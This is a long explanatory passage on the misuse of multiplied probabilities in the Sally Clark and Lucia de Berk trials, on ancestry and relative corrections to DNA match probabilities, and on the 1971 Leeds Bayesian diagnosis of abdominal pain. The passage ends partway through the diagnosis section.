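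Sesardic is right about the last point, which is also why Dawid cares more about the fallacy than about the squaring. The rest is less convincing. Meadow gave the jury no reason to think cot deaths independent, and the studies Sesardic cites for an increased risk of a second cot death put the increase at between two and six times. He does have reason to distrust such studies, because some cot deaths are undetected murders. A well-known 1972 paper presented an American family's loss of five babies as evidence that cot death runs in families. The mother later confessed to killing all five. She withdrew the confession, but a jury convicted her in 1995.

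Sesardic's strongest objection is to squaring the murder rate. If a parent kills a baby and doctors record a cot death, the next baby goes home to the same parent, so the risk of a second murder must be far higher than the risk of a first. He assumes that 10% of recorded cot deaths are murders, which makes single cot deaths 5.6 times as common as single murders. He takes the risk of a second murder as 10% and treats cot deaths as independent, which gives prior odds of 25 to 1 in favour of double murder. He then multiplies these odds by 5 for the medical evidence, which gives a probability of guilt above 99%.

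The result depends mainly on the 10% risk of a second murder, which nobody has measured. Sesardic took it from Joyce, who had assumed that double murders were a tenth as common as single ones and wrote that this was almost certainly too high. Sesardic rejects Hill's estimate of 0.78% because it came from a study of volunteers and left out hidden murders. The table below repeats his calculation of the prior odds with both figures.

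| Risk of a second murder | Cot deaths independent | Risk of cot death four times higher after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Joyce) | 25 to 1 for murder | 6.5 to 1 for murder |
| 0.78% (Hill) | 2 to 1 for murder | 2 to 1 for cot death |

The other inputs are also uncertain. The 10% share of hidden murders comes from Levene and Bacon, who say in *Sudden unexpected death and covert homicide in infancy* that it is impossible to be certain. *Ten Percent of SIDS Cases are Murder — or are They?* argues that current data suggest a much lower figure. The factor of 5 for the medical evidence comes from Dawid, who called his figures "entirely artificial" in his statement for the appeal. If that factor is right, the last cell of the table becomes odds of 2.5 to 1 for murder, or a probability of about 70%, which is too low for a conviction. Sesardic also uses rates for the whole population, because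 he could find no murder rate for families like the Clarks. Joyce notes that parents who kill are mostly poor and already known to social services.

Garstang and colleagues provide a rough check. Both deaths remained unexplained in 12 of their families, and the researchers classed the repeated deaths in two others as homicides or probable homicides. Some of the 12 may be undetected double murders, and a parent who had killed might avoid the programme. But for double murder to be 25 times as common as double cot death, nearly all of the 14 cases would have to be double murders.

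Sesardic shows that the statisticians' illustrations favour Clark less than they seem to, but he does not show that the odds favour murder. The comparison also leaves out explanations that mattered in this case, such as one natural death and one murder, or a natural death with an identifiable cause.

### Why the convictions fell

Evidence of an identifiable natural cause of death freed Clark. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body for testing, and the laboratory had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* at several sites, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. He told neither the prosecution nor the defence. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams was recalled to answer and did not mention the results.

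At the second appeal, in January 2003, the pathologist James Morris testified that overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. He relied on the bacteria and on white blood cells in the fluid, a sign that the body had been reacting before death. Dr Klein, a specialist in children's infections called by the prosecution, replied that the case did not resemble any such infection he had seen. The judges found both men equally impressive and did not choose between them. They had to decide only whether the evidence might have changed the jury's verdict, and they quashed the convictions because it might have.

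The Court of Appeal decided the case on the undisclosed microbiology. The judges had heard only brief argument on the statistics and no evidence, but they were sure that the figure of 1 in 73 million should not have been put to the jury as it was. They thought it very likely that the figure was badly wrong. (The judgment says that it "grossly overstates the chance" of two natural deaths, but must mean the rarity.) They remarked that if it were correct, a programme to protect babies born after a cot death would be a waste of effort. With full argument, they would "in all probability" have found in the statistics "a quite distinct basis upon which the appeal had to be allowed".

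### Two uncertain deaths in support of each other

Once the conviction for Harry's murder was unsafe, the conviction for Christopher's was too. The judges doubted that any jury could have been sure of murder from the evidence about Christopher alone. If anything had settled those doubts, it was Harry's death. Williams, too, changed his explanation of Christopher's death from an infection to a suspected smothering only after Harry died. Christopher's death also affected how Harry's was judged. Kirby reports in *Expert told court multiple cot deaths 'one in 73m'* that Meadow told the jury that each death had the marks of unnatural causes and that two deaths in one home strengthened his view.

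It is partly legitimate to interpret one death in light of the other, because if Clark had certainly killed one son, murder would be a more likely explanation for the other's death. But each piece of evidence should be counted only once. Suppose that she killed both babies or neither, and that the findings from each death, read alone, have a likelihood ratio of 3 for murder. If the two sets of findings are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 9. But if a pathologist reads Christopher's slides in light of Harry's death and reports a ratio of 9 for them, a jury that multiplies this by the 3 for Harry gets 27, because it has counted Harry's findings twice.

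The two sets of findings were not conditionally independent either. Most of them depended on Williams, much as the description in *Collins* had depended on John Bass, and a careless pathologist can produce suspicious findings in both bodies. Nobody else could check the bruises on Christopher, because Williams had not cut into them, or the torn lip, because he had photographed it badly. Before the trial, a prosecution expert had conceded that the apparent bleeding inside Harry's eyes was almost certainly caused by an error in preparing the slides.

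The prosecution also listed seven similarities between the deaths that it said went beyond coincidence, among them the babies' ages, the time of evening and their mother's presence. The judges thought only two were relevant, the signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury, and both depended on the disputed medical findings. The similar ages and the mother's presence were unsurprising, because babies of that age are at their most vulnerable and spend much of their time with their mothers.

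Some doctors had a rule that a second cot death in a family is suspicious and a third is murder. It became known as "Meadow's Law", but an editor's note to Hill's *Multiple sudden infant deaths* traces the claim about a third death to two American pathologists, who stated it as an opinion and gave no data. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning in the Cannings case, where three children had died. A court may consider the deaths together, and clear proof that a parent harmed one child is relevant to the others. But ruling out the known natural causes does not prove murder, however many deaths there are.

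## The multiplied p-values in the Lucia de Berk case

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced the children's nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison. The court had heard that an innocent nurse had less than a 1 in 342 million chance of being on duty for so many deaths and resuscitations. As in the Clark case, nobody could be sure that there had been any murders.

De Berk worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), her colleagues had been gossiping for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality when a child in her care suddenly died. Hospital officials then labelled eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts suspicious, and other suspicious deaths came to light at two hospitals where she had worked before. The court convicted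 her of four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004, the appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

### Three wards and one product

The figure came from Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who analysed the duty rosters at the prosecutor's request. He calculated a p-value for each of three wards. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance alone. He assumed that, under chance, an "incident" (a death or a resuscitation) was equally likely in every shift, whoever was on duty, and that incidents were independent of one another.

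On the children's ward, de Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all eight incidents fell in hers. Placing eight incidents at random is like drawing eight cards without replacement, so the chain rule gives

142/1029 × 141/1028 × … × 135/1022 ≈ 1 in 9 million.

Elffers adjusted this for the 27 nurses on the ward, any of whom would have come under suspicion with such a record, which raised it to about 1 in 335,000. The other two wards were at the Red Cross Hospital, where de Berk had worked in 1997. *Elaborated analysis* (Elffers, 2002) gives these inputs:

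| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents in her shifts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's ward | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 0.0000029854 |
| Red Cross 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 0.071559 |
| Red Cross 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.013661 |

The product of the three p-values is about 0.0000000029, or 1 in 342 million. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the same counts. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) does too, except that it misprints the 366 shifts on ward 41 as 336. Only 366 gives Elffers's p-value for that ward, which is 5/366.

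Three weeks earlier, Elffers's *Distribution of incidents of resuscitation and death in the Juliana Kinderziekenhuis* (2002) had put the chance at 1 in 6 billion. The figure changed because he later left out two incidents that were not among the charges.

### Why the product is not a p-value

Meester and colleagues show why multiplying the p-values is wrong by imagining a nurse who works on many wards. If she works on 20 wards and her record on each is unremarkable, with a p-value of 0.5, the product is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. By this method, any nurse who changes wards often enough will appear guilty of murder.

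Elffers's product is the probability that an innocent nurse would have at least as many incidents as de Berk on every one of the three wards. But a result can be just as extreme overall without being as extreme on every ward. For example, a nurse with p-values of 0.5 on each of two wards has a product of 0.25. Another nurse with p-values of 0.9 and 0.2 has a smaller product, 0.18, even though her record on the first ward is less extreme. If the wards are independent and only chance is at work, the product of two p-values is 0.25 or less about 60% of the time.

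The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a method that counts all these combinations. For three independent p-values with product P, the combined p-value is

P × (1 + L + L²/2), where L is the natural logarithm of 1/P.

For Elffers's product, L is about 19.65 and the bracket comes to about 214, so the combined p-value is 1 in 1.6 million instead of 1 in 342 million. For the nurse on 20 wards, the longer version of the formula gives 0.93, which is unremarkable, as it should be. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) says that Fisher's method would have given 1 in a thousand, but that does not follow from Elffers's three p-values. The method assumes that a p-value can take any value between 0 and 1. De Berk worked only one shift on ward 41, so the only possible values there were 0.0137 and 1, which makes 1 in 1.6 million somewhat too favourable to her.

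The prosecution had also charged her with four incidents for which Elffers had too little data. He wrote that the chance of her being involved in those too was "smaller still", so a full analysis could only confirm his conclusion. But multiplying by another probability below 1 always gives a smaller number, whether or not the new evidence is incriminating.

Correcting the multiplication would not have cleared de Berk, because the corrected figure of 1 in 1.6 million still sounds conclusive. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong get 1 in 3.8 million by pooling the three wards and testing the total. The more serious errors were in the counts and in Elffers's assumptions about nurses and shifts.

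### Counting incidents with a suspect in mind

The investigators had no formal definition of an incident, and the counts depended partly on the memories of people who knew whom they suspected. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado report that several medical experts called an incident inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk had been present. They also report that some events ended up in a neighbouring shift and that others went uncounted because they seemed to have an explanation. One event first attributed to de Berk was no longer counted as an incident after it turned out to have happened during her holiday.

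As an extreme example, suppose that the children's ward had 58 emergencies, spread evenly over the shifts. About eight would fall in de Berk's shifts and 50 in other people's. If reviewers found all of hers suspicious and all of the others explicable, they would produce the table that Elffers received, even though she had not affected anyone's health.

Much smaller errors can also change the result greatly. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong recalculated the children's ward figure assuming the investigators had missed a few incidents outside de Berk's shifts. One missed incident changes 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million, four change it to 1 in 30,000, and eight change it to 1 in 1,900. With Elffers's adjustment for 27 nurses, the last figure becomes about 1 in 70. Eight incidents would affect fewer than 1% of the 887 shifts she did not work.

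The roster data also contained errors. De Berk had worked three shifts on ward 41, not one. If she still had only one incident there, that correction alone raises the ward's p-value from 0.014 to about 0.04.

### The data that raised the suspicion

Elffers tested the suspicion against de Berk using the same incidents on the children's ward that had raised it. He tried to allow for this by adjusting for 27 nurses, but Meester and colleagues object that the number 27 is arbitrary. If someone wins a lottery, we can calculate the chance that the winner would come from their street, city or province, and none of these is the correct choice. A cluster on another ward or in another hospital would also have led to an investigation. With 100,000 nurses in place of 27, the same rough adjustment turns 1 in 9 million into about 1 in 90.

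Elffers also assumed that the ward had far more incidents than usual, which would itself suggest a crime. There were none the year before, but there were even more the year before that. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong report that the hospital's director did not tell the investigators about that earlier year, because the ward had a different name then.

Meester and colleagues leave out the children's ward to avoid using the data twice, and test only the Red Cross wards, with de Berk's three shifts on ward 41. Combining the two wards gives a p-value of 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. Their misprint affects this figure only slightly. But combining the wards is unfair to de Berk, because she worked mostly on ward 42, where incidents were more common. Keeping the wards separate and adding up only her incidents gives a p-value of 0.022, or 1 in 45. Elffers had said he would reject chance only below 0.001,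 so neither result met his own standard.

They also calculate likelihood ratios of 25 and 91 in favour of a higher incident rate in her shifts, depending on how they estimate the normal rate. Both are upper limits, because the calculation sets de Berk's rate at whatever value best fits her record. A higher rate would not by itself show that she murdered anyone. The Red Cross data are also less clean than this analysis requires, because detectives collected them when de Berk was already a suspect.

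### Nurses and shifts that differ

Elffers's model of chance leaves out ordinary differences between shifts. Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty. For most full-time nurses there, more deaths happened while they were at work than while they were away. Nurses also work runs of similar shifts, and one very ill patient can have several emergencies within a few days, so the same nurse may be present for all of them. This makes the incidents dependent even within a single ward.

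The hospital began to move babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to de Berk's children's ward at about the time she qualified for harder tasks. The transfers could explain why the ward had more incidents, and the harder tasks could explain why they happened during her shifts. Elffers began his count in October 2000, the month she qualified, though he reported that including the earlier period made little difference.

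Nurses also differ in how they work. A nurse decides when to call a doctor, and a conscientious one notices emergencies sooner, arrives early and leaves late, so more incidents are recorded during her shifts. Green and colleagues think this partly explains de Berk's figures. Such habits would have affected her results on all three wards, so the p-values would not be independent and Fisher's method, which requires independence, would be invalid too.

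Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated how much such differences could matter. Across the three wards there were 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, so an average nurse would expect about 3.13 in de Berk's 201 shifts. She had 14. They assume that nurses' incident rates follow an exponential distribution, in which many nurses have low rates and a few have very high ones. The probability of 14 or more incidents is then

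(3.13/4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021, or 1 in 49.

If every nurse had the same rate, their model would give about 1 in 180,000, so nearly all the change comes from the assumed differences between nurses. Hidden differences between families had a similar effect on the risk of a second cot death.

This is a lot of variation, although they call it modest. Under their assumption, the chance that one of two randomly picked nurses has at least twice the other's rate is two thirds. Nobody had measured how much nurses vary. The nurses they asked thought the differences were real, while the medical specialists thought nurses were interchangeable. If the standard deviation of the rates is half the average instead of equal to it, a similar calculation gives about 1 in 700. Green and colleagues say the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. None of these figures is the correct one, but they show that the answer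 depends on how much nurses' rates vary, which the court did not know.

(Richard Gill, who gave evidence to the committee that reviewed the case, is an author of all these critiques, and two of his co-authors had been experts for the defence. Their agreement is therefore not that of separate observers.)

### From the verdict to the acquittal

Elffers warned the court that ruling out chance did not prove guilt. His first report listed five other explanations, including that de Berk volunteered for the most difficult cases and that a colleague she liked to work with was causing the incidents. The judges asked de Berk to explain the deaths, and she could not.

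The appeal court wrote that "a statistical calculation of probability plays no part at all" in its verdict, but it still relied on the same reasoning from improbability as before, without giving a number that anyone could dispute. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong explain that the prosecution had to prove only one or two of the murders convincingly, and the court could then treat the rest as proven because so many incidents in one nurse's shifts seemed so unlikely.

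A calculation by the econometrician Aart de Vos, which Meester and colleagues describe, shows how much depended on the medical evidence. He started from prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that de Berk was a murderer and assigned likelihood ratios to four facts: 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a compulsion, and 1/2 for her never having confessed. Multiplying these gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%. Meester and colleagues object that he had no basis for the numbers. He also assumed that the facts were independent, although the same suspicion had influenced how people read several of them. Still, if the toxic substances prove nothing, their ratio is 1 and the probability of guilt falls to about 15%.

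The toxicological evidence did collapse. Metta de Noo, a doctor and the sister-in-law of the hospital's chief paediatrician, came to doubt it, and she and her brother, the philosopher of science Ton Derksen, applied for a review of the case. In October 2007 the review committee recommended reopening the case because scientists disagreed about whether one baby had been poisoned, according to Skipr's *Chronologisch overzicht zaak Lucia de B*, a Dutch timeline. The Supreme Court reopened it a year later, and in March 2010 the prosecutor asked for an acquittal. RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010) reports that an appeal court in Arnhem found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases the following month. The judges praised the nurses, including de Berk, and said that medical errors had shortened patients' lives.

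### Classifying deaths blind

In their report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green and colleagues advise investigators to keep experts "blind" by withholding facts they don't need for their task. One investigator knows the whole case and passes evidence to the experts. A pathologist decides whether a death is suspicious and records the decision before learning whether the suspect had access to the patient. A toxicologist tests samples without knowing whose shifts they came from. Green and colleagues want investigators to do this wherever practicable, and to tell the court that they did or explain why they did not.

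They do not think warning experts about bias is enough. In an experiment they cite, forensic pathologists read autopsy findings from an invented case. The pathologists were more likely to call the death a homicide if they had read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they had read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother.

Some pathologists defend using such information, arguing that the circumstances of a death are relevant to its cause. They may be right about death certificates. But a trial court considers the circumstances itself, so a pathologist who has already taken the suspect's presence into account causes the same kind of double counting as in the Clark case.

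Blinding works only if the pathologists also receive the deaths from other people's shifts. It also cannot reveal a cause that nobody has thought of, so Green and colleagues recommend a panel of experts who are independent of both the suspect and the hospital. When deaths rose on a neonatal ward in England, staff began to suspect a crime. A medical statistician worked out the date the increase began, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the ward had changed milk formula suppliers.

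## How DNA match probabilities are corrected for shared ancestry

Forensic scientists estimate how rare a DNA profile is with the product rule, which multiplies the frequencies of the genetic variants in the profile. The results are far smaller than the 1 in 342 million of the De Berk case. In the early 1990s, some geneticists argued that this multiplication was invalid. Others then measured how much the frequencies depended on one another, and laboratories kept the product rule, often with a correction.

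The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) defines a locus as a position on a chromosome and alleles as the alternative forms that the DNA can take there. At the loci used in forensic work, alleles differ mainly in how many times a short sequence repeats. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and a DNA profile lists these pairs for all the loci tested.

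Counting cannot show how common a whole profile is. As a committee of the National Academies noted in 1992, a pattern that is absent from a sample of 100 people could still have a frequency of up to 3%. Laboratories therefore count single alleles, which are much more common, and multiply twice:

- Within a locus, a person has two copies of an allele of frequency p with probability p². The probability of having two different alleles, with frequencies p and q, is 2pq, because either one could have come from the mother.
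- Across loci, the probabilities for the separate pairs are multiplied together.

If every allele in a profile has a frequency of 10% and the two alleles at each locus differ, the match probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 per locus. Over 13 loci, the standard number in the United States for many years, it is about 1 in 10²².

The first multiplication assumes that people choose their partners without regard to these alleles or to ancestry. The second assumes that alleles at different loci are independent, which is plausible for loci on different chromosomes after several generations of mixing.

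### The objection about subgroups

Lewontin and Hartl (1991), in *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing*, objected that the major racial categories contain ethnic subgroups that differ genetically because their members tend to marry each other. They argued that only extensive sampling of these subgroups could make it valid to multiply frequencies to get a match probability.

Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups that never intermarry, and an allele has a frequency of 15% in one and 5% in the other. The average frequency is 10%, so the product rule predicts that 1% of people have two copies. The true figures are 2.25% in the first group and 0.25% in the second, which average 1.25%. The extra 0.25 percentage points equal the variance of the allele frequency between the groups, and arise in the same way as the extra second cot deaths produced by differences in risk between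 families.

The error can be larger if the suspect and the real culprit both come from the first group. For two different alleles that each have a frequency of 15% there, the probability is 4.5% instead of 2%. If the same were true at all 13 loci, the product rule would make the profile look about 38,000 times rarer than it is. That is an extreme case, because alleles that are common in a group at one locus are usually offset by rare ones at another.

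*Comments on the Statistical Aspects of the NRC's Report on DNA Typing* replied that subgroups do violate independence, but that the effect depends on how much their allele frequencies differ, and that small differences have practically no effect. Some early evidence of large differences also turned out to be wrong. Laboratories had found far more people than expected with apparently identical alleles at a locus, but their method had often missed the second allele.

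The dispute reached the courts before it was settled. Kaye (2025) recounts in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* that several state supreme courts ruled that scientists did not generally accept the calculation. The 1992 report proposed a compromise, the "ceiling" method, which roughly means using the highest frequency found in any group for each allele. The proposal seemed to confirm that the usual method was in doubt. A second committee concluded in 1996 that the usual method was generally sound and the ceiling unnecessary, and courts almost invariably accepted the statistics after that.

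### Counting matches between different people

The second committee had much more data. If loci are independent, the proportion of pairs of people who match at two loci should be the product of the proportions who match at each. In 1992 the researchers Risch and Devlin compared 2.7 million pairs of profiles from FBI data. They expected 95.3 two-locus matches and found 104, a difference that could easily be chance. The National Research Council reports the same comparison for a larger database:

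| Group | Two loci, observed | Two loci, expected | Excess for two loci | Three loci, observed | Three loci, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33,131 | 33,013 | 0.4% | 291 | 321 |
| Black | 5,246 | 5,137 | 2.1% | 39 | 35 |
| Hispanic | 1,609 | 1,568 | 2.6% | 25 | 18 |
| East Asian | 864 | 830 | 4.1% | 13 | 6 |
| American Indian | 2,320 | 1,964 | 18% | 66 | 32 |

For two loci, the product rule is nearly exact among white and black people. It is least accurate among American Indians, who belong to many distinct tribes and have twice as many three-locus matches as the rule predicts. Fairley and Mosteller had wanted a similar count of pairs and triples of traits for *People v. Collins*.

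These counts cannot directly confirm a probability of 1 in 10²², because no database has enough people. The committee reasoned that if loci are nearly independent in pairs, they are unlikely to be strongly dependent in larger sets. That is plausible given how people inherit DNA, but it is an extrapolation. The counts also test the average over a whole racial group, so they provide little evidence about a suspect and a culprit from the same small community.

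### The Balding-Nichols correction

*DNA profile match probability calculation* (Balding and Nichols, 1994) deals with the possibility that a suspect and the real culprit may share alleles because they have a common ancestor. Ignoring this is consistently unfair to innocent suspects, though usually only slightly.

Their correction uses θ (theta), also written F_ST. It can be read as the probability that two alleles from different members of a subgroup are copies of the same ancestral allele, beyond the sharing found in the wider population. In the two-group example, θ is the variance of the allele frequency divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.0025/0.09, or about 0.028.

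The formula applies the chain rule. It asks how probable the profile is in another member of the subgroup, given that the suspect has it. Suppose that the suspect has alleles A and B, with frequencies p and q in the database. Each allele already seen makes another copy more likely:

- The next allele drawn from the subgroup is A with probability [θ + (1 − θ)p] / (1 + θ).
- After that, the next one is B with probability [θ + (1 − θ)q] / (1 + 2θ).
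- The other person could have inherited A and B in either order, so the product is doubled.

The match probability for the locus is therefore

2[θ + (1 − θ)p][θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)].

If θ is zero, this is 2pq. For p = q = 0.1 and θ = 0.03, each bracket in the numerator is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.127, and the result is

2 × 0.127² / (1.03 × 1.06) ≈ 0.0295.

The simple calculation gave a probability of 0.02 for one locus. The correction multiplies this by about 1.48. Over 13 loci, it multiplies the match probability by about 160, raising it from 1 in 10²² to about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁹. The correction matters more for rare alleles. If both alleles have a frequency of 1%, the probability for a single locus rises 14-fold.

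The National Research Council calculated the match probability in a real four-locus example for the white population. Simple multiplication gives 1 in 379 million. Correcting for shared ancestry gives 1 in 120 million when θ is 0.01 and 1 in 20 million when θ is 0.03. The ceiling method gives 1 in 2.7 million.

### Which value of θ to use

Researchers can estimate θ by comparing how often two alleles match within populations with how often they match when the populations are pooled. At one locus, the National Research Council found that two alleles matched 7.59% of the time, on average, within Canadian, Swiss, French and Spanish samples, and 7.45% of the time when the samples were pooled. This gives a θ of (0.0759 − 0.0745)/(1 − 0.0745), or 0.0015.

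The size of θ, the correction for shared ancestry, depends on which populations are compared. The University of Washington's *Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles* (2018) describes a survey of 446 populations and nearly half a million people that gave an overall θ of 0.02. That is slightly higher than the values US laboratories generally use, but it compares each population with the whole world instead of with a database for its own ethnic group. In *Worldwide Estimates Relative to Five Continental-Scale Populations*, Steele, Syndercombe Court and Balding (2014) compared national populations with continental ones and found mostly low values.

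Guidance differs between countries. The current US guidelines were issued in 2017 by SWGDAM, a working group of forensic scientists, and revised in 2021. They set θ at 0.01 for most groups and 0.03 for some isolated ones. The standard calculation, which follows the 1996 report, applies θ only where a person has two copies of the same allele and leaves 2pq unchanged. SWGDAM also gives the Balding-Nichols formulas and lets laboratories decide which calculation suits the population.

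The British Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance*, updated in 2024, recommends a θ of 0.03 routinely and up to 0.05 for small, isolated populations. The routine value is high enough to also allow for a culprit from a different ethnic group. In over 99.9% of simulated cases, using the database for the suspect's own group with a θ of 0.03 gave weaker evidence than using any of the other databases without a correction.

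The disagreement is partly about whether to assume that the suspect and culprit belong to the same subgroup. The National Research Council thought this unnecessarily cautious without a specific reason. But the British practice only slightly weakens the prosecution's case when a profile is complete, and it protects a suspect whose community nobody has sampled. In *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Maya Chortí* (2026), a study of an indigenous group in Honduras, raising θ from 0 to 0.03 makes a 23-locus match about 20,000 times more probable, but the probability is still only about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸.

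The correction can matter more for partial profiles from damaged samples. With three loci of the kind in the worked example, the match probability is 1 in 125,000 without the correction and about 1 in 39,000 with it.

### Brothers and other relatives

A close relative shares far more alleles with the suspect than a member of the same subgroup does. At any locus, two full siblings have inherited the same two alleles from their parents with probability 1/4, exactly one the same with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4. In the first case they certainly match. In the second, the remaining allele must match by chance, with an average probability of (p + q)/2, and in the third both must, with probability 2pq. The total is

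(1 + p + q + 2pq)/4,

which is 0.305 if both frequencies are 0.1. The table compares this with other relationships, using the National Research Council's formulas and the same allele frequencies.

| Other possible source of the DNA | Match probability per locus | Over 13 loci |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated person, simple multiplication | 0.02 | 1 in 10²² |
| Member of the same subgroup, θ = 0.03 | 0.0295 | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁹ |
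| First cousin | 0.04 | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Half-sibling, uncle or nephew | 0.06 | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Parent or child | 0.10 | 1 in 10¹³ |
| Full sibling | 0.305 | 1 in 5 million |

(Kaye gives 1 in 380 for a brother at four such loci, but that is the figure for five. For four it is 1 in 116.)

The National Research Council thought people had exaggerated the importance of unknown relatives, because one or two relatives hardly change the average match probability for a large population. With four loci, typical at the time, even a brother made little difference. Among 10 million unrelated people, one or two would match by chance, while the brother had a less than 1% chance of matching. With 13 loci, the brother is over 200 million times more likely to match than all 10 million strangers combined. Adding loci has made chance matches between strangers so unlikely that a brother, if there is one who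 could have committed the crime, is now the main alternative to the suspect.

The committee advised testing such relatives, or using the formulas for relatives if testing is impossible. Multiplying across loci also needs more care for relatives, because two loci in the British set, vWA and D12S391, are so close on chromosome 12 that siblings often inherit them together. The Forensic Science Regulator considers the product rule safe for these loci when the alternative source of the DNA is an unrelated person, but accepts leaving one of them out when it is a sibling.

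### The limit set by laboratory error

A match probability measures only the chance of a coincidental match. The suspect's profile may also match because someone mislabelled a tube or let the suspect's reference sample contaminate the one from the crime scene. Such an error is a shared cause of matches at every locus, so testing more loci cannot reduce the probability of a false match below the probability of the error. If the error happened once in 100,000 comparisons (an invented figure), it would be more likely than a coincidental match by the fourth locus of the worked example. Further loci would hardly strengthen the evidence, and the likelihood ratio could never exceed 100,000.

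A laboratory's true error rate is hard to establish. Kaye describes a dispute over whether to estimate it from laboratories' results on test samples. A laboratory that makes no errors in 100 tests could still have a true error rate of almost 3%, and an industry-wide average may not apply to a particular laboratory. Britain caps the reported strength of a match at about one billion, mainly because of doubts about independence rather than laboratory error, but that is still far higher than any measured error rate could justify.

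Shared ancestry was much easier to correct for than laboratory error. Geneticists knew how shared ancestry makes people genetically alike, so they could describe its effect with one parameter, θ. Researchers could also count false matches directly in databases of thousands of people known to be different. Where θ was uncertain, a laboratory could choose a high value without weakening the evidence much. Laboratory errors have many causes, and assuming a cautiously high error rate would remove most of the strength of a DNA match.

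Retesting a separately stored part of the original sample can reveal a laboratory mix-up, but testing extra loci from the same tube cannot. A retest would not have helped a homeless man in a case Kaye cites, because his DNA really was on the fingernails of a murdered millionaire. The homeless man had been in hospital at the time of the murder, and paramedics who had treated him a few hours earlier had probably carried his DNA to the victim.

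## Overlapping symptoms in computer diagnosis of abdominal pain

In 1971 a computer in Leeds diagnosed patients with sudden abdominal pain by multiplying the probabilities of their symptoms. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues, who developed the system, found that it was right in about 92% of cases, compared with about 80% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The calculation assumed that symptoms are independent of one another among patients with the same disease, which they are not. The same assumption had produced very bad figures in court, but it apparently did little harm to the accuracy of these diagnoses.

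The system chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for patients in whom doctors found no serious cause. The statistician Bland, in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, describes how such programs work. The prior for each disease is its share of past patients. The program multiplies this by the proportion of past patients with the disease who had the first symptom, then by the proportion who had the second, and so on:

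P(disease) × P(symptom 1 given disease) × P(symptom 2 given disease) × …

After doing this for every disease on the list, it divides each product by the total, so that the posteriors add up to 100%. For a choice between two diseases, this amounts to multiplying the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per symptom.

*The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* (Charniak, 1983) explains why most researchers on artificial intelligence in medicine rejected the Bayesian approach. In its pure form it needs an impossible number of statistics, and the only way around this seemed to be to make "absurd" assumptions of independence. Nineteen symptoms that are each present or absent can occur in 524,288 combinations, and no hospital has enough appendicitis patients to measure how common each combination is. If the symptoms are independent, 19 proportions per disease are enough, one for each symptom.

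### The Leeds trial

Between January and December 1971, de Dombal and colleagues studied 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. They gave the computer the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, had recorded on first seeing each patient. The clinical team did not see the computer's answer. The researchers compared the computer's and the clinicians' diagnoses with the final one, which surgeons usually made at an operation.

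| Source of diagnosis | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 279 of 304 | 91.8% |
| Most senior clinician | 242 of 304 | 79.6% |
| Registrars | – | 77.0% |
| House surgeons (266 patients) | – | 72.2% |

The computer correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior clinicians 75. It misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis six times, compared with 27 times for the clinicians. Ten of the computer's 25 failures were largely unavoidable, because eight patients had conditions that were not on its list and the doctors could not agree on the data for two others. The comparison also favoured the senior clinicians, who often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer.

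In a longer series of 552 patients, the computer diagnosed 91.5% correctly and the senior clinicians 81.2%. But the clinicians improved during that trial. The share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again after the trial ended. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from doctors examining patients more systematically rather than from the computer's arithmetic.

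### Why symptoms of one disease overlap

*Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a teaching chapter for medical students, says departures from independence are "probably the rule rather than the exception". Schwartz, Baron and Clarke (2013), in *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis*, give the example of loss of appetite and nausea. Both come from a disturbed gut, which appendicitis may or may not cause. Let p be the probability that appendicitis disturbs the gut, and let q and r be the probabilities that a disturbed gut causes loss of appetite and nausea. Both symptoms then occur with probability pqr. Multiplying their separate probabilities, pq and pr, counts p twice.

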